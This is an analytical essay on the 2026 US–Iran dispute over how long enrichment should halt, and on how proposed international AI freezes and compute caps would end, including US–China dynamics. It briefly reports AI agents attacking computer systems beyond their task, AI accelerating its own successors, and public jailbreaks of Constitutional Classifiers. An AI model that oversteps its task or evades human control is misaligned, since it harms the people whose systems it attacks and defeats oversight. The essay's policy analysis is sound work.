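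The IAEA board replaced the mandate on 20 November. Murphy (2025) reported for Reuters that this was the main purpose of a resolution that also demanded information on the bombed sites "without delay". The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), treats the old Council resolutions as back in force and calls for a report on Iran's uranium and centrifuges before each quarterly meeting. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) gives the vote as 19 to three, with 12 abstentions. Iran answered that the board could not revive Council resolutions that had ended, and formally cancelled the Cairo agreement.

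No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, so a majority could keep the reports going, but the UN's sanctions monitors depended on the Security Council. According to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, snapback had revived a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council needed consensus to appoint its members and never reached it. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal, supported by 11 members, to renew the panel for another year. Russia had objected at the start of the session that the agenda item no longer existed, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France suggested that governments might find another way to enforce the sanctions, and the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to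 keep monitoring* (2026) mentioned one model, the monitoring team that several countries set up after Russia ended the UN panel on North Korea in 2024.

Inspectors still have a legal right to visit Iran's nuclear sites, whichever side is correct about Resolution 2231, because Iran's basic inspection agreement under the NPT has no end date. Even Russia accepts that the agreement remains in force. In practice, Iran has let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not into the ones that Israel and the United States bombed. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that the continuing war made inspections there impossible.

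That month the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for failing to explain the old uranium traces. The agency had been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of 60 percent enriched uranium since June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) described further sanctions as unlikely, since Russia and China can veto any new measures.

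## The 2026 dispute over how long Iran should stop enriching

In February 2026 the United States wanted a nuclear deal with Iran that would never expire. By June, after a war, President Trump was suggesting that a 15-year halt to enrichment would be enough, and Iran wanted a shorter one. The memorandum the two countries signed that month did not set the length of the halt, and they had still not agreed on one by early December.

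### From no end date to 15 years

Oman mediated several rounds of talks in February. On the 24th, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff reportedly told a private gathering that any deal should last indefinitely (Shafaq News, *Any Iran nuclear deal should last indefinitely, says Witkoff*, 2026, citing Axios). In Geneva two days later, the Americans demanded that Iran dismantle its nuclear facilities at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz and hand over its enriched uranium, on terms that would never expire. Iran rejected permanent limits (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*, 2026).

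Iran instead offered to stop most enrichment for three to five years, a source told the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while it went on enriching to 1.5 percent for a research reactor in Tehran. Less than a week earlier, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had publicly denied offering any suspension, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026). After the pause, Iran would enrich only to fuel its planned reactors and would not accumulate enriched uranium gas, according to officials who spoke to the Arms Control Association for *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*. If their description is accurate, some limits would have outlasted the pause.

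The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in early April, and US Vice President JD Vance led a delegation to Islamabad for talks on 11 and 12 April.

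The Americans proposed in Islamabad that Iran halt enrichment for 20 years "at a minimum", according to one of Axios' sources. Iran renewed its February offer of up to five years, as Sanger and Pager reported in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment*. Trump then wavered on the 20-year figure.

| Date in 2026 | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | No expiry | Three to five years |
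| 11–12 April | 20 years | Up to five years |
| 14 April | Trump says he dislikes the 20-year limit | No new offer |
| 15 May | Trump says 20 years is enough if it is "a real 20 years" | Willing to suspend, but not for 20 years |
| 14 June | Trump suggests he would accept 15 years | Less than 15 years |

The April remarks appear in Davenport's *Trump Dismisses Using Nuclear Arms Against Iran as Talks Stall* (2026), the May ones in Davenport and Rostampour's *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (2026), and the June ones in Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026).

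The United States made almost all the visible changes in position. Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, relaying CBS News, did report in June that Iran would "in principle" stop enriching for 15 to 20 years and dismantle its nuclear sites in return for phased financial relief. But Davenport's later account still described Iran as seeking a shorter halt, so the CBS figure probably reflected what American officials hoped to get.

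### Why the length became negotiable

In February, one side wanted permanent terms and the other refused them. A suspension offered a way around this. Sanger and Pager explained that Iran could stop enriching for 20 years and still claim that it had not given up its right to make nuclear fuel. The two sides could then negotiate over the number of years and compromise on a figure in between.

The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 had stopped Iran from enriching uranium to near weapons-grade levels, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026). Iran would have needed time to rebuild its plants anyway, so it would have given up less in the first years of a suspension than it would have before the strikes.

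The later years of a halt matter more, though a government that discounts the future will give them less weight. If the first year places a burden of 1 unit on Iran and each later year counts for 0.9 of the year before, the total burden is 4.1 units for a five-year halt, 7.9 for 15 years, 8.8 for 20 years and 10 for a permanent halt. On these figures, the American move from 20 years to 15 reduced the burden by less than one unit, while a move from five years to 15 would have almost doubled it. This may be why Iran resisted 20 years nearly as firmly as a permanent ban.

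For the United States, a full halt had the advantage of being stricter than the JCPOA, which had let Iran enrich throughout. A shorter halt could therefore constrain Iran more than a longer cap. Suppose Iran would otherwise do *C* units of enrichment work a year. The JCPOA's limit of 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, which do about one unit each, would have prevented *C* − 5,060 units a year for ten years. A halt prevents all *C*, so it prevents as much work as the ten-year cap after

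10 × (1 − 5,060/*C*) years.

If *C* is 8,800, roughly the annual capacity of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz in late 2013, the answer is a little over four years, so Iran's five-year offer would pass that test. If Iran would otherwise have built a plant capable of 50,000 units a year, the answer is nine years, because a cap of 5,060 is then almost as strict as a complete halt.

A 15-year halt would prevent more enrichment than the JCPOA's 15 years of limits. If Iran had installed advanced centrifuges as fast as the JCPOA allowed, it could have done roughly 95,000 units of enrichment work over those 15 years. The JCPOA also had rules on many other matters, and as of June 2026 the two sides had not agreed on equivalents.

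| | JCPOA, first 15 years | 15-year halt discussed in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 3.67 percent | None |
| Enrichment work | Up to about 95,000 units | None |
| Uranium stock | 300 kg of gas at up to 3.67 percent | Not agreed |
| Building centrifuges before expiry | Advanced models, at a limited rate, from the end of year 8 | Not agreed |
| Inspections | Daily access to Natanz and wider access under the Additional Protocol | Not agreed |

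Iran's stock of enriched uranium could matter more than the length of the halt. If Iran kept its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, 1,000 advanced centrifuges at a secret site could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week, compared with about 46 weeks under the limits in the JCPOA's first ten years. A 15-year halt that let Iran keep the stock would have protected less well than the JCPOA against a rush for a bomb.

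Iran offered to dilute the stock at home, while the United States wanted it out of the country. Diluting it to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would raise the time needed by those 1,000 centrifuges to about 20 weeks. It would also produce almost nine tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than 40 times what the JCPOA allowed.

Iran may well have hidden centrifuges. Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026) cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Iran may have moved thousands of them into Pickaxe Mountain, a deep site near Natanz. Iran denied any nuclear activity there. Inspectors have never visited the site, and the IAEA has warned for years that it cannot account for all of Iran's centrifuges.

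### Objections to a date, and to permanence

Opponents of an end date could repeat the main complaint about the 2015 deal, that Iran would only have to wait. Trump had made that complaint himself, and Sanger and Pager noted the risk that his own agreement would resemble the deal he had left. In April he told the New York Post that he did not want Iran "to feel like they have a win". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in May that a final deal had to dismantle Iran's enrichment sites and remove its enriched uranium. Davenport and Rostampour doubted that he would accept any future Iranian enrichment.

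The complaint is weaker against a full halt than it was against the JCPOA. If Iran really dismantled its plants, it would have to start rebuilding them in year 16, whereas the JCPOA let it begin making advanced centrifuges before the limits expired. But Iran would have had 15 years of sanctions relief to pay for the work. The complaint applied more strongly to Iran's five-year offer. A five-year halt that began in April 2026 would have ended in April 2031, only three months after the JCPOA's cap on enrichment levels was due to lapse.

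Iran still objected to a permanent ban on the grounds that the NPT gives it a right to enrich uranium, a claim the United States disputes. Two rounds of bombing would also have made it harder for its government to accept a lasting restriction that other non-nuclear-weapon states do not face. Hakan Fidan, the Turkish foreign minister, warned in April of a "serious obstacle" if enrichment became an all-or-nothing question.

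The United States and the E3 hold that snapback has already put Iran under a permanent UN ban on enrichment, which Iran rejects. A halt with an end date would replace that ban with a temporary limit that Iran accepts. This could still be a good exchange if inspectors could verify the halt.

Trump's phrase "a real 20 years" was also about enforcement, since he said Iran's guarantees were not good enough. Davenport reported that monitoring did not seem to be a major subject in Islamabad. Days later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that a deal without inspections would be "an illusion of an agreement".

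### What the June memorandum settled

Trump signed the memorandum at Versailles on 17 June, and Iranian President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran. Its 14 paragraphs declared an end to the war and postponed most of the nuclear questions (Iran Watch, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026).

Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons. The two sides agreed to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum method. They also agreed "to discuss the issue of enrichment" in the talks on a final deal. The text does not mention a halt, a permanent ban or any number of years. Until there was a final deal, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

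In exchange, the final deal would end American and UN sanctions on an agreed schedule. The United States also promised to develop a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran. Iran received some benefits sooner, including permission to sell oil. Critics in both American parties called the memorandum a win for Iran.

The two governments gave themselves up to 60 days to negotiate and reach the final deal and could extend that deadline only by mutual consent. Another paragraph made the start of the negotiations depend on earlier steps, such as lifting the American blockade, letting ships through the strait and issuing oil waivers.

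### How the 60 days ran out

The first talks, in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June, created working groups on nuclear issues, sanctions, monitoring and disputes. Vance said the talks had made good progress on nuclear matters. Iran's foreign ministry said the Americans had presented their positions but that nobody had discussed details.

By then the truce was close to breaking down. About a week after the signing, Iran began firing on ships using a route along the Omani coast that Iran did not control. The United States struck Iran, cancelled the oil waivers and restored the blockade. The Jamaica Gleaner's *US-Iran peace deal misses 60-day deadline* (2026) reported no sign that detailed nuclear talks had begun when the 60-day period ended on 17 August.

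Pakistan had hoped for an extension, but the two sides did not agree to one. The memorandum's text plainly includes a 60-day deadline, but Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, denied that it set one, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says no 60-day deadline in Islamabad understanding with US* (2026). Iran could argue that the 60 days had never started, because the United States had not kept up the steps that were meant to precede the negotiations. Baghaei also said that American violations had made the period "no longer relevant", according to Argus Media's *Iran says 60-day MOU window 'no longer relevant'* (2026).

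Iran had a reason to let the time run out, because it had promised ships free passage through the strait "for 60 days only" and could then claim the right to charge them. Trump responded to the missed deadline by announcing "Economic Warfare" against Iran.

In September, after the lapse, Davenport wrote that Iran did not appear to be taking concerted steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. The memorandum's promise to keep the programme unchanged had no expiry date of its own, but by then both sides had broken so much of the agreement that fear of further strikes probably restrained Iran more than the promise did.

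### The position in November and December

The talks that resumed in the autumn were mostly about the strait. On 22 September Iran sent the United States a seven-day plan for ending hostilities and reopening the strait. The American reply focused on nuclear issues, according to Xinhua's *Iran says conveyed positions regarding U.S. response to proposed plan through Qatar* (2026). Qatar presented a new draft in late October, but a senior Iranian official told Mills and Hafezi that it contained only unacceptable ideas (*Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war*, 2026).

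The sides now disagreed about when to discuss nuclear limits as well as how long the limits should last. Iran wanted the United States to first end the blockade, lift recent sanctions and reduce its forces, while American officials wanted any comprehensive agreement to include nuclear terms from the outset. On 1 November a source told The Jerusalem Post that there had been no progress on the nuclear issue (*US-Iran talks progress, but nuclear disputes remain*).

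Raz Zimmt, an Israeli specialist on Iran, told the newspaper that each side wanted irreversible concessions while offering ones it could take back. The United States could restore a blockade after lifting it, but Iran could not easily recover uranium it had given up. Iran wanted its frozen assets, which Washington could not easily recover once Iran had them. Changing the length of the halt would not by itself solve this problem.

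On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic issues. The next day, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium, and asked for access. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) said the agency was presumably worried about Iran moving uranium towards a nearby enrichment plant that inspectors have never visited.

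Trump had not entirely dropped the idea of a deal. On 21 November he told Fox News that he wanted a "permanent" agreement that a future "incompetent president" could not undo, according to Inquisitr's *Trump seeks 'permanent' deal to prevent Iranian nuclear weapon* (2026). But the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that he was arguing for a 20-year deal that would bind later presidents. Neither remark was a formal offer, and he may have meant much the same by both, since 20 years is five presidential terms.

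Araghchi said in an interview reported on 6 December that diplomacy was still possible. The United States would have to meet Iran's seven demands or take steps to build confidence before technical talks could begin, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). Trump suggested a 15-year halt in June, but Iran has not publicly accepted any halt longer than the five years it offered in April.

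## How proposed AI freezes would end

The United States and Iran argued over how many years the restrictions on Iran's nuclear program should last. Proposals for an AI freeze, an agreement that temporarily stops or caps the development of more capable AI, more often say the freeze should end when AI is safe enough to develop further. They seldom explain how anyone would establish that. Finke (2026) observed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that earlier authors had concentrated on the restrictions and paid little attention to how they would end, which some people see as an obstacle to any agreement.

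### What a freeze would limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted one of the stricter proposed freezes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their draft centres on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a developer may use to train one AI model. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover models well behind today's leaders.

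Inspectors could enforce such a cap because training at this scale takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The parties would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Companies could still run the models they already had.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same computing power. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without monitoring. Over five years, the best permitted model would improve as much as if the cap had been raised 243-fold. Finke assumes a cap on computing power alone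 and accepts that AI would keep improving under it.

Governments could instead ban AI systems that have certain abilities, such as copying themselves without human help. Finke thinks such a ban might never need relaxing because it would target the danger directly. But nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that developers could not get around.

Most proposed freezes are meant to end because a broad, permanent limit would also block the benefits of better AI. Even Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can build it safely.

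### From a six-month pause to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The companies were to use the time to agree on safety rules. No leading company stopped. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

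Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing for slower AI development. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours. None of them was proposing a freeze. Amodei wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting model training, and Altman said that progress would still be rapid.

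Amodei wrote that American companies could slow down together, but by no more than their lead over Chinese companies, or the Chinese companies would overtake them. Finke puts that lead at about seven months. Amodei also wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. If both figures are right, American companies cannot gain that much time unless China slows down too.

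Amodei set out a series of possible agreements with China, summarised in Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Harder ones would require tests before release, or put a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls. The restriction would then be unequal, because China would accept a limit on its AI while the United States continued to restrict its access to chips.

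In the statements that Berkowitz reported, nobody said how long a slowdown should last. Amodei's "year or two" described how much time would be useful and was not a proposed term. The firm numbers came at the end of November and were much smaller. Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. This wait has a clear end but restarts with each new frontier model. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Häggström, a critic who thinks development should stop altogether, called the 14 days wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

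Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the wait. A week later he sounded more open to a pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support one if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. But he doubted that such an agreement could last, according to *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

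### Finke's four criteria

Finke imagines a compute cap agreed by China and NATO members, and uses four criteria to compare ways of deciding when to raise it.

- *Accuracy* is whether the limit loosens only when the danger has really fallen. A good condition has to work even though some companies will try to meet it on paper and some opponents of AI will try to keep it from being met.
- *Verifiability* is whether everyone can tell that the moment has come, using evidence that all the parties trust.
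- *Preservation of sovereignty* is whether a state has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks. Finke expects more cheating if it has none.
- *Precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used the same method successfully.

| Way of ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
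| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One AI project for the whole world | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both research on making AI safe and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects. It is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. A fixed time limit gets a low grade because the date arrives whether or not anyone has made AI safer, and because developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years getting ready for its end. The time limit's high grade for precedent looks too high given New START and the Iran deal.

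An agreement with no end date gets a medium grade for accuracy because the parties could all agree to end it, and would presumably do so only if they thought the risk had fallen. The grades for incidents seem too high because, as Finke himself points out, harmless behaviour by the models that a freeze allows is poor evidence about the stronger models it forbids. Someone who wanted the freeze to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

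Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He does not convert his grades into scores, but a rough calculation shows that the result depends on this ranking. If each grade is worth one, two or three points and the criteria are weighted four, three, two and one in his order, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 points and a fixed time limit gets 19. If all four criteria count equally, the time limit comes first with nine points and preparedness gets eight. Finke's ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and a less frightened government might well prefer a fixed time limit.

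### Five years, two more, and four months' notice

Finke's recommendation combines several of these methods. The parties would cap training compute for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI that escapes human control. If the parties accepted them, the organisation would judge when AI developers had met them, and the cap would rise in steps. If the parties had not agreed on conditions by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

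The first term gives the parties time to write conditions that nobody can write well today. Finke took the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on binding limits. He argued that AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits should come first and the rules for lifting them later. The parties would also learn how the cap affected safety research. These are reasons to have a first term, but Finke gives no calculation for setting it at five years or the extension at two years.

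Finke does give a reason for the four months' notice. A state could withdraw if extraordinary events made the agreement too dangerous for it. His example is a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A party that gave notice on the day the work began could therefore resume training as the building was finished, but a party that took two months to discover the site would have to wait two months longer. Four months is also fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author had analysed.

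Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up. To support this, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, although any one party could end that treaty for everyone after a minimum term.

Whether a freeze ends or continues by default matters more than its exact length. Under Finke's plan, a state that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to end. He suggests that consent from a chosen group of parties might be enough to move to the next phase. A simple majority would not work with the membership he imagines, because China would have one vote against more than 30 from NATO. China would surely insist on a veto, and the United States probably would too.

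### Freezes without a date

Scher and colleagues would keep their limits until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They leave the details open but suggest that governments might require

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving problems over several years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
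- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single AI project under global monitoring that "proceeds with due caution".

Governments could add tests for other problems, such as unemployment or the concentration of power. Each added test would make the freeze harder to end, and some of these problems have no agreed solution even without advanced AI.

They acknowledge that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk, but think it might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. They reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones might be dangerous to rely on. They therefore want governments to prepare for a long halt, even if leaders later decide a shorter one is acceptable.

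An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want the council to be small so that it can change the rules quickly, though with two members, either could presumably block a change. Scher and colleagues also admit that the halt might end before the danger does. If leaders suspected a secret project elsewhere, they would have to weigh the risk of letting it succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

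A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, has a simpler test. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The buy-in requirement would give the public a say that Finke's organisation would not. But the statement does not define a consensus or include a way to measure public support.

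Some authors propose a permanent freeze. Finke's example is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which he reads as advising people never to develop AI beyond certain capability levels.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would start a pause, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or stop specified work. This asks less of governments at the outset than a permanent speed limit, because they would give up nothing until a sign appeared. They would still need a rule for letting the work resume, which would raise the same difficulties as in any other freeze.

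### Who decides that the danger has passed

The designs differ most in what happens when the parties cannot agree.

| Design | Example | In a deadlock | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The 2023 letter's six months, though as a minimum | The limit ends | None |
| Renewable term | Finke's five years plus two | The limit ends | Only through the parties' decision on renewal |
| Condition | Scher and colleagues' draft | The limit stays | Direct, if the test is sound |
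| Staged increase | Finke's cap, once the parties accept conditions | The cap stays at its current level | Direct, with a new judgement at each step |
| No end | Aguirre, as Finke reads him | The limit stays | None, so it could outlast the danger |

Critics object that if a freeze ends only when certain conditions are met, whoever judges those conditions can veto its end. This is a serious problem if the judges are governments, because a state content with its position could keep finding the evidence inadequate, and the others could not prove bad faith. Finke noted that a global AI project would raise the same problem, because any state whose membership was essential could prolong the freeze by staying out.

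A council of scientists would have less to gain from delay. But Finke expects governments to disagree with the council about which risks matter most and how much risk is acceptable. Some might refuse to sign an agreement that left the decision to the council.

Parties could avoid needing a judge by writing a precise test, but a developer might pass it without making its AI safe. Finke cites *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have loosened its limits for a system that outsiders could defeat.

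If a freeze ends only when certain conditions are met, whoever judges those conditions can block its end. A fixed end date also creates a veto if extending the freeze takes everyone's consent, because any one party can refuse. Negotiators have to choose which of these vetoes to accept. If an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, lifting the limits too early would be the worse mistake, so the freeze should continue if the parties deadlock. Someone who thinks that danger is remote would worry more about delaying cures and economic growth by years.

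The main objection to ending a freeze on a fixed date is that the danger may not have passed by then. Suppose that in each year of a freeze researchers have a 10 percent chance of making further development safe enough. They would have a 41 percent chance of succeeding within five years, and a two-year extension would raise it to 52 percent. If the yearly chance is 5 percent, the figures are 23 and 30 percent. Nobody knows the real yearly chance, so nobody can choose a date and be very confident that the work will be finished by then.

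A freeze that ends too soon may still be worthwhile, because it would give researchers five more years, the kind of benefit Amodei expects from a year or two. A fixed end date also forces governments to return to the question, while a freeze that lasts until some condition is met could leave it unanswered indefinitely if nobody is working to meet that condition. Finke suggests using a fixed term as a stopgap while the parties work out something better. That seems its most defensible use, provided that the limits stay in force if the work runs late.

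Raising a compute cap in steps would reduce the harm from a mistaken judgement, since developers and inspectors could study each new generation of models before allowing the next. Scher and colleagues warn that nobody can say what scale of training would produce a dangerous model, so it is hard to know how small the steps would have to be. Better training methods would also allow more capable models under the same cap. If methods continued to improve threefold a year, about two years of progress would have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the cap, without any vote by the parties.

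## Would a fixed end date reassure a trailing state or start a race?

The United States has the most capable AI, and China is the trailing state, close enough to catch up. A freeze with identical rules for both would still be unequal, because it would stop the race while the United States was ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argued that China will not accept a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. A five-year freeze is not permanent, but its end date meets only part of China's objection, and some kinds of freeze could end in a very large jump in AI capability.

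### What China objects to

When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good AI governance. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted harsher comments in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. The newspaper chose these experts, so their comments are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese specialists think in private.

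*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two conditions in a CCTV post that many observers read as China's terms for the talks. The United States would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition and show that any rules bound its own companies equally.

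An American columnist heard a similar worry in Beijing, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). When the columnist brought up the nuclear coordination that Washington and Moscow built after the Cuban missile crisis, an unnamed person replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is only one remark, but it suggests why a promise of stability may not appeal to a country that expects to overtake its rival.

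These objections are more about American motives than about how long a slowdown would last. An end date would help with the fear of permanent second place, but it would not by itself remove American export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing considers an attempt to hold back its development and which Amodei wants to keep. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually goes six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). When a freeze expired, China might be free to train much larger models but lack the chips to do it.

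China would also have to believe that the United States would respect the date. In 2015, Iran accepted limits with end dates, and the United States left the deal less than three years later. China could retaliate far more effectively than Iran, which makes an American exit less likely but does not rule it out.

Goldstein and Salib rely on a threat rather than an end date to bring China into a deal that slows both countries. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to "throttle" China, presumably by restricting its access to chips and computing power. The threat might work if China believed that signing would end the throttling. But the United States would keep the power to throttle China after the freeze, which is the commitment problem again, and the threat itself would support the Chinese suspicion that safety is a pretext.

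China's position may change. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) thought China's first reaction probably reflected geopolitics, and that Beijing might reconsider as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress suggested that China's leaders may be more afraid of a reckless American company losing control of its AI than of a Chinese company doing so. If they are, a freeze would give them something they want even if it kept China in second place.

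### How far behind China is

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. More recently, a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that an American model first passed the Epoch index score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 April 2026, six months before Kimi's release on 23 October. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months, so seven is still a reasonable starting point.

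China is much further behind in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimated that quarterly sales of AI computing power have doubled every nine months since 2024. If China's stock of chips doubled at that rate, it would take nearly two and a half years to reach the current US total.

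The lead could also change once development slowed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides China's capabilities into those it builds with its own chips, talent and data and those it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one). Under a freeze, Chinese developers would have no new American models to learn from, but they would have years to learn what they could from existing ones.

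### The gap under three kinds of freeze

Suppose a five-year freeze begins with the United States seven months ahead, and the compute cap equals the largest American training run so far. If the freeze limits only training, both countries can keep buying chips to run their existing models. China could match the size of the American run by putting more of its chips into a single run, or by waiting until it has more chips. The remaining gap would then depend mainly on who had better training methods.

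If Chinese methods advance by *s* months for every month of American progress, the gap after *t* months is

7 + (1 − *s*) × *t* months.

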